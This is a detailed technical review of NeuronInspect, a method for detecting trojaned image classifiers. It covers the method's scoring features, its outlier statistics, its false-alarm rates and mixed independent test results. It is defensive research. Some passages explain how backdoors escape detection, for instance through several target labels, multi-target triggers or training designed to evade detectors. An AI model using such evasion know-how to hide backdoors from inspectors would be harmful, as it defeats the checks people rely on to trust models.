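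Other researchers got scores far below 0.99. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, ran one of the two detectors on networks from the first round of the TrojAI competition, where the triggers were randomly generated polygons. Its AUC was 0.45 on one architecture and 0.51 on another, no better than guessing. They call the detector data-limited but use the abbreviation for the data-free one, so it is unclear which they ran. Neural Cleanse did no better, with AUCs of 0.56 and 0.42. Both methods had done very well in their inventors' own tests, and researchers proposing a rival method may not have tuned them as carefully.

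Even when the method works, it doesn't show that heatmaps of clean images are persistent. Like Akhtar and Jalwana's search, it changes the images, which can activate a dormant backdoor. The method also compares activity inside the network, so the patches don't have to look alike. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* notes in an appendix that the universal patch can be much sparser than a complicated trigger.

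The search also takes a lot of computation. With two images for each of 43 traffic signs, every suspect label has 84 images from other labels, so the search must optimise 3,612 individual patches in addition to the 43 universal ones. Each patch takes many passes to optimise, whereas NeuronInspect would need 3,698 backward passes in total for the same images.

### Persistence in topology

"Persistence" has another meaning in trojan detection, taken from a branch of mathematics called persistent homology, where it measures how long a feature, such as a separate piece or a loop, survives as a threshold changes. NeuronInspect instead measures persistence across images, with the threshold fixed.

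Hu and colleagues use topological persistence to improve trigger inversion. They treat the reconstructed trigger's mask as a landscape and lower a threshold from the highest peak. If two peaks have heights of 1.0 and 0.6, with a valley at 0.2 between them, a second piece appears at 0.6 and merges with the first at 0.2, so its persistence is 0.4. The search penalises the square of the persistence of every piece except the most persistent one, which favours triggers in a single piece without limiting their size or shape.

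Zheng, Zhang and colleagues measure the persistence of loops formed by connected neurons. They define the distance between two neurons as 1 minus the correlation of their activity, then connect neurons whose distance is within a threshold that they gradually raise. If four neurons form a ring with sides of 0.2 and diagonals of 0.7, a loop appears at 0.2 and fills in at 0.7, so its persistence is 0.5. The most persistent loop lasted significantly longer in 70 trojaned digit classifiers than in 70 clean ones. In the trojaned network they examined more closely, this loop contained a link between an early layer and a late one, which they interpret as a shortcut from the trigger to the answer.

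That comparison used images with the trigger, but the difference remained with clean images altered one pixel or small patch at a time. A detector trained on twelve such topological measurements had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.69 on the two TrojAI architectures. It needs a collection of models already labelled as clean or trojaned, whereas NeuronInspect needs only the model under inspection.

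## Combining the three features and flagging a label

NeuronInspect computes a sparseness, a smoothness and a persistence score for every label. To decide whether the network is trojaned, it adds up each label's three scores and tests whether any label's total is unusually low. If so, it reports a trojan and names that label as the target.

### The weighted sum

For each label, Huang and colleagues calculate

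combined score = λsp × sparseness + λsm × smoothness + λpe × persistence

The three λs are weights, and they differ between the two datasets in the paper:

| Dataset | Sparseness | Smoothness | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 labels) | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 labels) | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Multiplying all three weights by the same number multiplies every label's combined score by that number, so it doesn't change how much any label stands out. The GTSRB weights can therefore be divided by 10 to give 0.1, 0.1 and 1, which differ from the MNIST weights only in smoothness, which counts ten times as much on MNIST.

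A feature's influence depends on how much its weighted score varies between labels, because anything the labels have in common cancels when the program compares them. Persistence therefore doesn't necessarily have the most influence on GTSRB, despite its weight of 10. If sparseness varied by 1,000 units between labels and persistence by 20 pixels, the GTSRB weights would turn these into 1,000 and 200, and sparseness would have more influence than persistence. Huang and colleagues do not report the unweighted scores, so we can't tell which feature had the most influence in their tests.

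They also don't specify how to combine scores from several images. Persistence gives one score for a whole set of heatmaps, while sparseness and smoothness give one score per heatmap. Summing the sparseness and smoothness scores over ten images instead of averaging them makes their influence ten times as large.

### Choosing weights for a new dataset

Huang and colleagues do not explain how they chose their weights. If they tried several sets and kept the one that flagged the right label, their results are better than an inspector could expect on an unknown model. All their trojaned GTSRB models had the same target, label 20, so weights that happened to suit that label would have worked on all of them.

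Copying the published weights is risky because the right values depend on the image size, the network and the scale of the pixel values. The default weights in trojanvision, for example, amount to using persistence alone unless the sparseness and smoothness sums are very large.

An inspector with a collection of models known to be trojaned could choose the weights by experiment. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) similarly uses a set of backdoored models to decide which indicators to keep in a detector, though its indicators are computed from a model's parameters. It repeats the choice for each dataset or network architecture. According to the paper, some indicators may be redundant, work only for certain backdoors or even hinder detection, and the same could be true of heatmap features. But most buyers of a single model have no such collection. With enough data, they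 could train their own trojaned models, but they would have to guess what triggers an attacker might use.

A simpler method needs only the model under inspection. It divides each feature by its spread across the labels and adds the three results with equal weight. This removes the effect of the units, but a useless feature then counts as much as a good one. The sum may also count brightness two or three times, because a faint heatmap tends to lower all three scores.

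Multiplying the three scores would avoid the need for weights. Changing the units of one feature would multiply every label's product by the same factor, leaving the comparison unchanged. But a label with a persistence score of 0 would get a product of 0 no matter how large its other scores were.

The inspector should choose a method before looking at the scores, because trying new weights until a label stands out will eventually turn up a "trojan" in a clean model.

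### What each feature adds

The method flags a label when its anomaly index, which measures how far the label's score lies from the typical score, is above 2. Huang and colleagues ran one ablation, a test that removes or replaces parts of a method to see what they contribute. The true target in this test was label 20.

| Features used | Anomaly index | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three combined | 4.03 | 20 |
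| Sparseness only | 1.73 | None |
| Smoothness only | 1.36 | None |
| Persistence only | 2.9 | 20, 26, 12 |
| Persistence measured by mean squared error | 2.48 | 20, 26 |
| Persistence measured by structural similarity (SSIM) | 1.79 | None |

This result is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' statement that each feature finds the target by itself "in most cases". Here two of the three features missed the target, and the third flagged two wrong labels along with it. Elsewhere they write more cautiously that each feature can "sometimes" reveal a backdoor. The stronger statement may be true of their other models, but they don't report separate results for each feature on those. The ablation probably covers a single model, since 4.03 is also the index they report for an 8-by-8 trigger in the bottom right corner.

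The combined score can still separate a target label better than any single feature does. A clean label that is low on one feature by chance may be high on another, so these deviations partly cancel in the sum, while a target label that is somewhat low on all three moves further from the rest with each feature added. Suppose the three features vary independently among the clean labels and are weighted equally in units of their own spread. A clean label with an index of 2.9 for persistence and average values for the other two then has a combined index of 2.9/√3, or about 1.7, and is not flagged. If the indices in the table all belong to label 20, its combined index is (1.73 + 1.36 + 2.9)/√3, or about 3.5.

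The best possible weights would raise this to about 3.6 under the same assumptions, so the reported 4.03 is slightly better than expected. Chance could easily explain the difference, because a measure of spread based on only 43 labels typically has an error of nearly 20%. If the features rise and fall together, as they do when brightness drives them, the sum helps less and may still falsely flag a clean label with a faint map.

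The last two rows of the table are ambiguous because Huang and colleagues may have used the replacement measure alone or as part of the combined score. If it was part of the combined score, replacing the persistence measure lowered the index from 4.03 to 2.48 or 1.79, so the combination depended heavily on that one measure. SSIM is also high when two images are alike, whereas the XOR score is low. A test that looks only for low scores would therefore pick out the least similar images under SSIM unless the researchers reversed the sign, which the paper does not mention.

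### The anomaly index

A common way to find outliers is to flag values more than three standard deviations from the mean. Leys, Ley and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting outliers*, object that an outlier shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which makes it harder to detect. With ten labels, no score can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is, so this rule could never flag one.

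Huang and colleagues follow the remedy in that paper and use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The program finds the median of the labels' scores, measures each score's distance from it, and takes the median of those distances. The anomaly index is then

anomaly index = |score − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the middle, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations. R Documentation's *MAD function to detect outliers* explains that the factor is 1 divided by 0.6745.

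Take ten labels with these combined scores:

| Label | Score | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 47 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 55 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 49 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 66 | 15 | 2.53 |
| 5 | 20 | 31 | 5.23 |
| 6 | 50 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 58 | 7 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 45 | 6 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 53 | 2 | 0.34 |

The median score is 51 and the median distance from it is 4, so NeuronInspect divides each distance by 5.93. It flags label 5, which has an index of 5.23. Label 4's index also exceeds 2, but its score is above the median, and NeuronInspect flags only low scores. A rule that flags scores three standard deviations from the mean would not flag label 5, which is only 2.5 away.

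Neural Cleanse applies the same test to the sizes of its reconstructed triggers, including the threshold of 2 and the restriction to low scores. *AEVA* (2021), which inspects models without access to their weights, also uses the MAD and assumes that the labels' scores follow a normal distribution.

Huang and colleagues don't mention the factor 1.4826, but they call their index "normalized", which suggests that they used it. Without it, a threshold of 2 would be only 1.35 standard deviations below the median, and about 9% of clean labels would fall that low if the scores were normally distributed.

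### False alarms when there are many labels

Even with the factor, a clean network has one chance of a false alarm for every label. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the middle. If the scores of n clean labels are independent and normal, then

chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − 0.023)ⁿ

The chance of at least one false alarm is about 21% for 10 labels and about 63% for 43. These figures hold only if the median and the MAD are exact. With 10 labels, the MAD can easily be off by a third, which makes false alarms even more common.

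Flagging a label whenever any one feature is low would cause more false alarms than combining the features before testing. With three independent features, a ten-label model would have 30 chances of a false alarm, and the probability of at least one would be about 50%.

About 95% of normally distributed values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, so ordinary labels rarely have an index above 2. This figure is often misread as the probability that a flagged label is an outlier. Wang and colleagues, for example, write that a label with an index above 2 has a probability of more than 95% of being an outlier. The chance that a flagged model is trojaned also depends on how common trojans are. By the calculation above, if 10 of 100 ten-label models are trojaned and the detector catches them all, it also flags about 19 of the 90 clean ones, so only about 35% of the flagged models are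 trojaned.

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, point out that with any fixed threshold, a false alarm becomes nearly certain as the number of scores grows. They let the threshold rise with that number:

threshold = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/n))

Here β is the false-alarm rate that the inspector will accept for the whole model, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For β = 5%, the formula gives these thresholds:

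| Number of labels | Chance of a false alarm at threshold 2 | Threshold for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 | 63% | 3.04 |
| 1,283 | Almost 100% | 3.94 |

In the GTSRB ablation, the combined score would still pass at 4.03, while persistence alone would no longer flag any label.

Real scores do not always follow this calculation. It predicts that about 29 labels in the face-recognition network with 1,283 labels would be flagged by chance alone. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 labels in the trojaned version, which is close to that prediction. But no label in the clean version reached an index of 2, which would have been practically impossible if the scores had been independent and normal.

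### Scores that cannot fall below zero

One reason for fewer false alarms is that NeuronInspect's three features are all sums of absolute values or counts of pixels. None can be negative, so neither can the combined score. Scores that cannot fall below zero often have a long tail of high values and a short tail of low ones, and NeuronInspect tests only the short tail.

For example, suppose the logarithms of the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. The MAD is then 20% of the median, and a label must score below 41% of the median to get an index above 2. Only 0.14% of clean labels fall that low, compared with 2.3% when the scores themselves are normally distributed. The chance of a false alarm drops to about 1% for 10 labels and 6% for 43.

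The floor also limits how suspicious a target label can look. The lowest possible score is 0, whose distance from the median is the median itself, so

anomaly index of a low score ≤ median / (1.4826 × MAD)

This limit falls below 2 once the MAD exceeds about 34% of the median (1/(2 × 1.4826) ≈ 0.34). NeuronInspect then cannot flag any label, even one whose heatmap is completely blank.

| MAD as a share of the median | Highest possible index | Score needed for a flag |
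|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 | Below 70% of the median |
| 20% | 3.4 | Below 41% of the median |
| 30% | 2.2 | Below 11% of the median |
| 40% | 1.7 | No score is low enough |

A "clean" verdict can therefore mean that the labels' scores varied too much for the test to work. An inspector can show whether this happened by reporting the highest possible index with the verdict. For the model in the ablation, the index of 4.03 implies that the MAD was at most 17% of the median, so the scores must have been fairly close together. Scores might vary much more in a network trained on labels of very different difficulty, or with far more images for some labels than others.

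Taking logarithms of the scores before the test removes the limit, because the logarithm of a number near zero can be as low as you like. In the example above, however, the logarithms are exactly normal, so the false-alarm rates go back up to 21% and 63%. The inspector would also need a higher threshold.

Xiang and colleagues use reciprocals for a similar purpose in their detector. A label with a tenth of the typical score has ten times the typical reciprocal, and the reciprocal grows without limit as the score approaches zero. Using reciprocals in NeuronInspect would make a nearly blank heatmap look extremely suspicious, whatever made it faint.

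### Other ways to reach a verdict

Some detectors replace the threshold with a probability. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, search for the inputs that favour each label most strongly and record by how much its logit can exceed the others. They set aside the label with the largest value and fit a distribution to the remaining ones. Since these values are always positive, they use a gamma distribution, which has no negative values. If H is the fitted probability that a clean label has a smaller value than the suspect, and there are K labels, then

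p-value = 1 − H^(K − 1)

The p-value is the probability that at least one of K − 1 clean labels would reach the suspect's value by chance, so it accounts for the number of labels. If only 1% of clean labels would reach that value, the p-value is 9% for a model with 10 labels and 34% for one with 43. Neither is below the 5% that *MM-BD* requires for a detection. However, with ten labels, the program has to estimate the whole distribution from only nine values.

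Some evidence suggests that p-values of this kind keep false alarms down. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) applies the same idea to small perturbations that change a label, and the false-alarm rate on its 25 clean classifiers was well below the nominal rate. The average p-value in one version was 0.59, compared with 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated test.

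Choosing a distribution raises a problem similar to the one with the weights, because an inspector with one unknown model cannot test which distribution best separates clean models from backdoored ones. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report on the winning entries in a contest that included backdoor detection, describes trying every distribution in a standard software library. The team chose the exponential because it separated the two groups best, and flagged a model when its p-value was below 0.08.

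The exponential distribution would also be a poor fit for NeuronInspect's test. If the combined scores followed it, the MAD would be 69% of the median, and no label scoring below the median could have an index above 0.97.

The threshold varies even among detectors that use the MAD. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) looks for suspicious pairs of original and target labels, and uses thresholds of 7 and 3 for different attacks. Researchers who know where the backdoor is can see which threshold works, but an inspector has to choose one in advance.

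### Models with two or three labels

A test for outliers needs enough ordinary labels to compare with. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma et al., 2022) proves that Neural Cleanse cannot detect a trojan in a model with two labels. The median lies halfway between the two scores, so both are the same distance from it, and that distance is also the MAD. Each label's index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. The proof holds whatever the scores measure, so it also applies to NeuronInspect.

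With three labels, the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring scores. The method flags the lowest label when the gap below the middle score is more than about three times the gap above it. If the three scores are drawn at random from a uniform range, it flags the lowest label 25% of the time. Classifiers with only two or three labels, such as approve/reject or low/medium/high risk, would need a different test.

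### Several target labels

An attacker can also weaken the comparison by giving a network many backdoors, each with its own target label. In the worked list of ten scores, suppose that more labels become targets and their scores fall to 20, starting with the lowest:

| Target labels | Median score | MAD | Index of each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 51 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 51 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
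| 4 | 51 | 11 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 36 | 16 | 0.67 |

NeuronInspect would still detect the trojan with two target labels. With four, the MAD nearly triples, so NeuronInspect would pass the model as clean even though the targets' scores are as low as before.

Wang and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested Neural Cleanse with a separate trigger for each target. It detected up to 3 targets among 10 labels on MNIST, 8 among 43 on GTSRB, 24 among 65 in one face-recognition model and 375 among 1,283 in the other. Attackers may have little reason to stay within these limits, because in all but the largest of the four models, the researchers could plant a trigger for every label without reducing accuracy on clean images. In the largest, the triggers began to work less well once more than 15.6% of the labels were targets. Huang and colleagues tested several triggers for one label, but do not report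 a test with several target labels.

Attacks that use one trigger for several targets are even harder to detect. In these attacks, the label that the trigger produces depends on what the image originally showed. Xiang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on them, with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. On GTSRB, it detected 85% of the models with a single target but only 25% to 35% of those with 20 or more. On the ten-label CIFAR-10 photographs, detection fell from 55% with one target to 20% with two. Two low scores out of ten should hardly affect the MAD, so this drop probably came from the search for triggers rather than the outlier test.

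Their own detector, UMD, averaged 85% to 91% on the three datasets. It reconstructs a trigger for every pair of original and target labels, and groups the pairs whose triggers also work on each other. It calculates the MAD only from the pairs outside that group, so the suspected pairs don't affect the baseline they are compared against. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021), which studies networks that recognise three-dimensional shapes, likewise leaves out several of the most extreme scores before estimating what is normal.

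NeuronInspect produces no triggers that an inspector could try on other labels, but the inspector could look for a gap in the sorted scores. With four targets in the list above, four labels score 20 and the next lowest scores 50. That gap is obvious on a plot, even though the index is only 1.9. Neural Cleanse allows a similar check. When Wang and colleagues planted too many backdoors in a GTSRB model for the outlier test to work, the reconstructed triggers for the target labels were still smaller than all the others and recognisable by eye.

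Neither check works if every label is a target, because no clean labels are left for comparison. The inspector would then need heatmaps from other networks known to be clean.

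## Trojaned models caught and missed in tests

Huang and colleagues report that NeuronInspect flagged the right target label in every kind of trojaned model they tried. Two other groups later ran it on different networks, and it missed nearly all of their trojaned models. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and its cause is unclear.

### Tests by NeuronInspect's inventors

Huang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on the MNIST digits and the GTSRB traffic signs and poisoned 1% of the training images. The target label was always 5 for the digits and 20 for the signs.

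The setup table lists 50,000 training images and 35,288 test images for MNIST, which together are more than the dataset contains. Two entries were probably swapped, and 35,288 is the number of training images for the signs. If so, the attack added about 350 poisoned images to label 20, while a sign label has about 820 training images on average. That might be enough to weaken the label's ordinary gradients and so lower its scores.

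On MNIST, NeuronInspect flagged label 5 at every trigger size:

| Trigger size in pixels | Anomaly index |
|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 3.64 |
| 2 × 2 | 6.67 |
| 3 × 3 | 6.22 |
| 4 × 4 | 6.05 |

The single pixel has the lowest index, which fits the smoothness formula, since an isolated bright pixel counts as rough. But each index seems to come from a single network, so the difference could also be chance.

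The traffic-sign test was larger. Huang and colleagues used 20 trojaned models, covering two trigger patterns, each in five sizes and two positions. They also ran Neural Cleanse on these models. The table shows averages over the four models for each trigger size.

| Trigger size in pixels | NeuronInspect's mean index | Neural Cleanse's mean index | Models in which Neural Cleanse flagged the target |
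|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3.16 | 2.65 | 4 of 4 |
| 8 × 8 | 3.90 | 2.77 | 4 of 4 |
| 10 × 10 | 3.90 | 2.52 | 4 of 4 |
| 12 × 12 | 3.74 | 2.17 | 1 of 4 |
| 14 × 14 | 3.60 | 1.67 | 0 of 4 |

NeuronInspect flagged only label 20 in all 20 models, with indices from 3.04 to 4.03. Neural Cleanse flagged only label 20 in 11 models, label 20 and a wrong label in two, only wrong labels in two, and nothing in five.

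Neural Cleanse looks for abnormally small triggers, so it unsurprisingly misses the largest square, which covers 19% of a 32-by-32 image.

Most of these indices would also exceed the stricter thresholds that limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The lowest traffic sign index is about equal to the threshold for 43 labels, 3.04, and all four MNIST indices are well above the threshold for ten labels, 2.57.

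Still, the 20 successes are weaker evidence than they look, because the models differed only in their triggers. They shared a dataset, a network design, a target label (label 20) and a set of weights for combining the features. If something about label 20 made it easy to flag, detection would have been easier in all 20 models. Huang and colleagues also tested one clean sign network and found that no label stood out, which gives some reassurance. They do not report how often each trigger worked, or how much the index varies when the same attack is repeated.

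### Whole-image and multiple triggers

Huang and colleagues also trained a sign network with a translucent trigger that covered the whole image. They give its transparency as 10%, which probably means the trigger made up a tenth of the blended image. NeuronInspect's index was 2.24 and Neural Cleanse's was 1.44, so only NeuronInspect detected the trojan.

The only result reported for a blended trigger is an index of 2.24, which narrowly passes the usual threshold of 2 but falls well short of the stricter 3.04. This one model is therefore little evidence that the method reliably detects blended triggers.

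Another test used identical triggers in different corners of the image, all leading to the same label. Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect both detected these trojans. As the number of triggers grew, Neural Cleanse's index fell sharply, while NeuronInspect's stayed relatively high.

### Running time

NeuronInspect was ten times as fast as Neural Cleanse on the sign models and similarly faster on the digit models, where it took 3.8 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 44. Pang and colleagues later measured a larger difference on their own models, where NeuronInspect took 46 seconds and Neural Cleanse took about 1,800.

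Because NeuronInspect is fast, an inspector could use it to screen a large collection of models, or run it first and save trigger inversion for the suspicious ones. But a quick first check is only useful if it catches most trojans, because the models that pass it never get the slower second check.

### TrojanZoo's independent test

Pang and colleagues tested NeuronInspect in TrojanZoo against eight attacks, using ten trojaned models per attack. The main comparison appears to use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten labels, and ResNet18, a much deeper network than those in the original tests. The trigger was usually an opaque 3-by-3 patch.

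For each trojaned model, they recorded the anomaly index of the true target label. The table gives the means, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Attack | Distinguishing feature | NeuronInspect | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 1.28 (0.21) | 3.08 (0.65) |
| TrojanNN | Pattern that strongly excites chosen neurons | 0.59 (0.11) | 2.69 (0.47) |
| Reflection Backdoor | Reflection of another photograph | 0.78 (0.06) | 2.48 (0.51) |
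| Targeted Backdoor | Patch in random positions | 1.11 (0.34) | 2.44 (0.38) |
| Latent Backdoor | Backdoor that survives further training | 0.86 (0.87) | 2.12 (0.20) |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | Separate module added to the network | 0.71 (0.10) | 0.04 (0.02) |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | Backdoor meant to evade detectors | 0.41 (0.05) | 2.67 (0.51) |
| Input-Model Co-optimization | Trigger and network optimised together | 0.52 (0.13) | 1.66 (0.25) |

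NeuronInspect's mean index was below 2 for every attack. Pang and colleagues do not report how many models it flagged, but the standard deviations suggest very few. For six of the attacks, an index of 2 is more than three standard deviations above the mean. The index varied most for Latent Backdoor, so NeuronInspect may have caught one or two of the ten models with that attack.

The low values also suggest that lowering the threshold would not have helped much. If the labels' scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen label has an average index of about 0.8. Six of the eight means are between 0.41 and 0.86, so in those models the target label was about as ordinary as any other. Even the 1.28 for BadNets is hard to interpret, because the index measures distance from the median in either direction. The target's score may have been slightly high, whereas NeuronInspect looks for low scores.

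Targeted Backdoor has the second-highest mean, which is also odd. Its patch moves around during training, so it should leave no fixed spot in the heatmap, and persistence should help least with this attack. With values this low, the order of the attacks may be mostly noise, but it doesn't suggest that NeuronInspect was detecting a trigger's position.

Neural Cleanse's index averaged above 2 on six of the eight attacks. Its index of 3.08 on BadNets is close to the value Huang and colleagues measured on the smaller sign triggers, so detection on the photographs was still possible for at least one method. TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse, also averaged above 2 on six attacks. ABS, which looks for neurons that abnormally raise one label's score, averaged above 2 on all seven attacks to which it applied.

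A detector that gives trojaned models high indices can still raise false alarms. *SecurityNet* (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on publicly available models and counted every detection as false. Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of those trained on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The first figure is close to the 21% that a threshold of 2 would flag by chance with ten labels. Neural Cleanse's lead over NeuronInspect is real, but its indices on trojaned models alone make it look more dependable than it is.

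### Composite and reflection triggers

In a separate comparison from 2022, researchers ran several detectors on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models and 40 trojaned ones. Half of the trojaned models had composite triggers, which combine ordinary features from the dataset instead of adding a foreign patch. The other half used reflections of other photographs as triggers.

The researchers chose the threshold for each of the first three methods in the table that best separated the trojaned models from the clean ones. One of these methods, DeepInspect, trains a second network to generate possible triggers.

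| Method | Composite triggers caught | False alarms | Reflection triggers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronInspect | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| TABOR | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DeepInspect | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The researchers' own method | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

NeuronInspect did about as well as guessing, with an accuracy of 60% on the composite set and 55% on the reflection set. Choosing the threshold after the test makes any detector look better than it is. With 20 trojaned and 20 clean models, even random scores average about 59% accuracy at the best threshold.

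The composite result may contain a weak signal. The four models with the most suspicious scores were all trojaned, which would happen only about 5% of the time if the scores were random. The corresponding probability for the two reflection models is 24%, so that result is unremarkable.

TABOR did no better, although it reconstructs triggers rather than relying on heatmaps of clean images. These two attacks are evidently hard for several kinds of detector. The test is good evidence that NeuronInspect misses them, but it doesn't explain the low index on an ordinary patch in TrojanZoo.

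### Possible reasons for the difference

Unusual triggers can account for part of the gap. Composite and reflection triggers have no fixed compact shape, and some of TrojanZoo's attacks do more than add a simple patch. But Huang and colleagues used BadNets and got an index of 6.22 on MNIST with a 3-by-3 patch, so the trigger alone cannot explain why BadNets averaged only 1.28 in TrojanZoo.

The pictures are a more plausible cause. The corners of an MNIST image are nearly always black, so they are of little use for classification, and almost nothing else shows up in the heatmap near a trigger placed there. In a photograph, the same corner may contain sky, grass or part of the object, and these ordinary features can produce gradients that hide a faint trace of the backdoor. The indices for small patches fit this explanation, since they are highest on digits, lower on signs and lowest on photographs.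 However, the networks and settings also changed between these tests, so the results can't isolate the effect of the pictures.

ResNet18 could have caused trouble by itself, because most of the evidence that clipped heatmaps look alike for every label comes from large networks.

The researchers also planted the backdoors differently. For BadNets, Pang and colleagues took a clean network and trained it further on poisoned data, which they observe keeps the trojaned network close to the clean one. The target label may then keep its ordinary features and therefore a normal heatmap. Huang and colleagues describe training on clean and poisoned images together, which could change the target label's features more. When Pang and colleagues trained trojaned networks from scratch, most of the attacks became somewhat more effective, but they do not report NeuronInspect's index for those networks.

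NeuronInspect's settings are the most obvious possible explanation. Pang and colleagues used the default weights in trojanvision. Relative to persistence, these give sparseness one ten-thousandth of the weight that Huang and colleagues gave it on GTSRB, so TrojanZoo's NeuronInspect results probably depended almost entirely on persistence.

In Huang and colleagues' ablation, persistence alone still found the target, along with two wrong labels, so the weights may not fully explain the failure. The threshold of 0 for switching pixels on could also have contributed, by letting random noise dominate the persistence score.

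Settings that work for one way of training a model can also fail for another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a detector for language models that flagged every backdoor in the paper. But two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate both scored about 5% above the detector's threshold. The published false-alarm rate came from models trained in only one way. Huang and colleagues likewise used one way of training for each dataset, so their results do not show that the weights would suit a network trained differently.

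TrojanZoo's version of NeuronInspect may not match the original, because Huang and colleagues leave out several details needed to implement it. DeepInspect, another of the five model detectors, also did badly in TrojanZoo, with a mean index below 0.8 on every attack, so the benchmark's code or settings may be part of the cause. But DeepInspect also failed to separate clean from trojaned models in the composite and reflection test, so the method itself may be weak.

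A fault in TrojanZoo cannot be the whole explanation unless the composite and reflection test had a similar fault. The most reasonable conclusion is that NeuronInspect worked on small networks that classify digits and signs, with settings that suited them, but there is no good evidence that it works on photographs.

### An experiment to find the cause

The two sets of results differ in many ways at once, so a useful experiment would change one thing at a time. It could start from the sign networks on which NeuronInspect succeeded:

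1. Run TrojanZoo's version on those same networks, first with its default settings and then with Huang and colleagues' weights. If the index stays near 4 in both cases, the code and the settings are not to blame. If it recovers only with the original weights, the defaults caused at least part of the failure.
2. Keep the traffic signs and the trigger, but replace the small network with ResNet18. TrojanZoo already includes this combination, and its clean version classifies 98% of the signs correctly. A sharp fall in the index would implicate the network.
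3. Keep the small network and replace the signs with CIFAR-10 photographs. A fall here would implicate the pictures.
4. Plant the same backdoor in two ways, by training from scratch and by retraining a finished clean network. A difference would show that the attacker's training method matters.

An opaque square would be the best trigger for all four steps, because both groups used one and it should be among the easiest to detect. The target label should vary from model to model. The experimenters should also choose the weights on a separate set of models, since new pictures or a new network may need new weights. Otherwise, in the second and third steps, they could mistake the effect of poorly chosen weights for an effect of the network or the pictures.

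Twenty trojaned models per condition would be enough to distinguish a detector that catches 90% from one that catches 20%. Each condition also needs clean models, because weights that raise the target's index might also raise the index of clean labels. The first step would be quick, since NeuronInspect takes less than a minute per sign model.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

No comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to include new measurements of NeuronInspect. Jia and colleagues come closest. They list NeuronInspect, Neural Cleanse and TABOR as the existing methods that suit someone who outsources training, but they test only Neural Cleanse, which they call the most commonly studied of the three. They cite Huang and colleagues' own figure for NeuronInspect's speed.

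One alternative makes no assumption about what a backdoor looks like. The customer sends parts of the same training job to several cloud providers and compares the models they return. Honest providers should return similar models, and a backdoored model should differ from them. When half of the providers were malicious, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. It can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model, the situation NeuronInspect was meant for.

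Other recent detectors work on finished models but don't use the shape of a heatmap. The detector in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, for example, inspects only the model's parameters and needs no images, so it avoids the problem of a backdoor that stays dormant on clean images.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) uses trigger inversion to inspect versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It briefly searches for a trigger for each label, and flags the label if the search progresses unusually fast and the resulting trigger works on many images. On a set of object photographs, the triggers it found for the true target labels worked on 73% to 99% of images, at least 50 percentage points more than the triggers for any other label. The attacks included a blended trigger and one that slightly warps the whole picture. NeuronInspect has the least supporting evidence for these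 kinds of trigger, although the models are too different for a direct comparison.

Most of these results come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector being tested. An attacker who knows which test an inspector will use may be able to train a model to pass it. Pang and colleagues showed this for four other defences, but not for NeuronInspect.

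## Clean classifiers that look trojaned

NeuronInspect flags a label whose heatmaps differ from those of the other labels, but a clean classifier can also have such a label. Huang and colleagues tested only one clean model per dataset, which is too few to estimate how often this happens. The clean MNIST model had an anomaly index of 1.77 and the clean traffic-sign model had 1.34, both below the threshold of 2.

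The MNIST figure is uncomfortably close to the threshold. The traffic-sign figure, 1.34, is oddly low if it is the highest index among 43 labels. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, fewer than 2% of clean models would have a maximum that low. The scores may have a short lower tail, or 1.34 may be the index of label 20, the usual target, rather than the highest index. Huang and colleagues do not specify which.

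### How little a few clean models can show

If a detector's true false-alarm rate is r, the chance that n clean models all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that n passes leave open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest false-alarm rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
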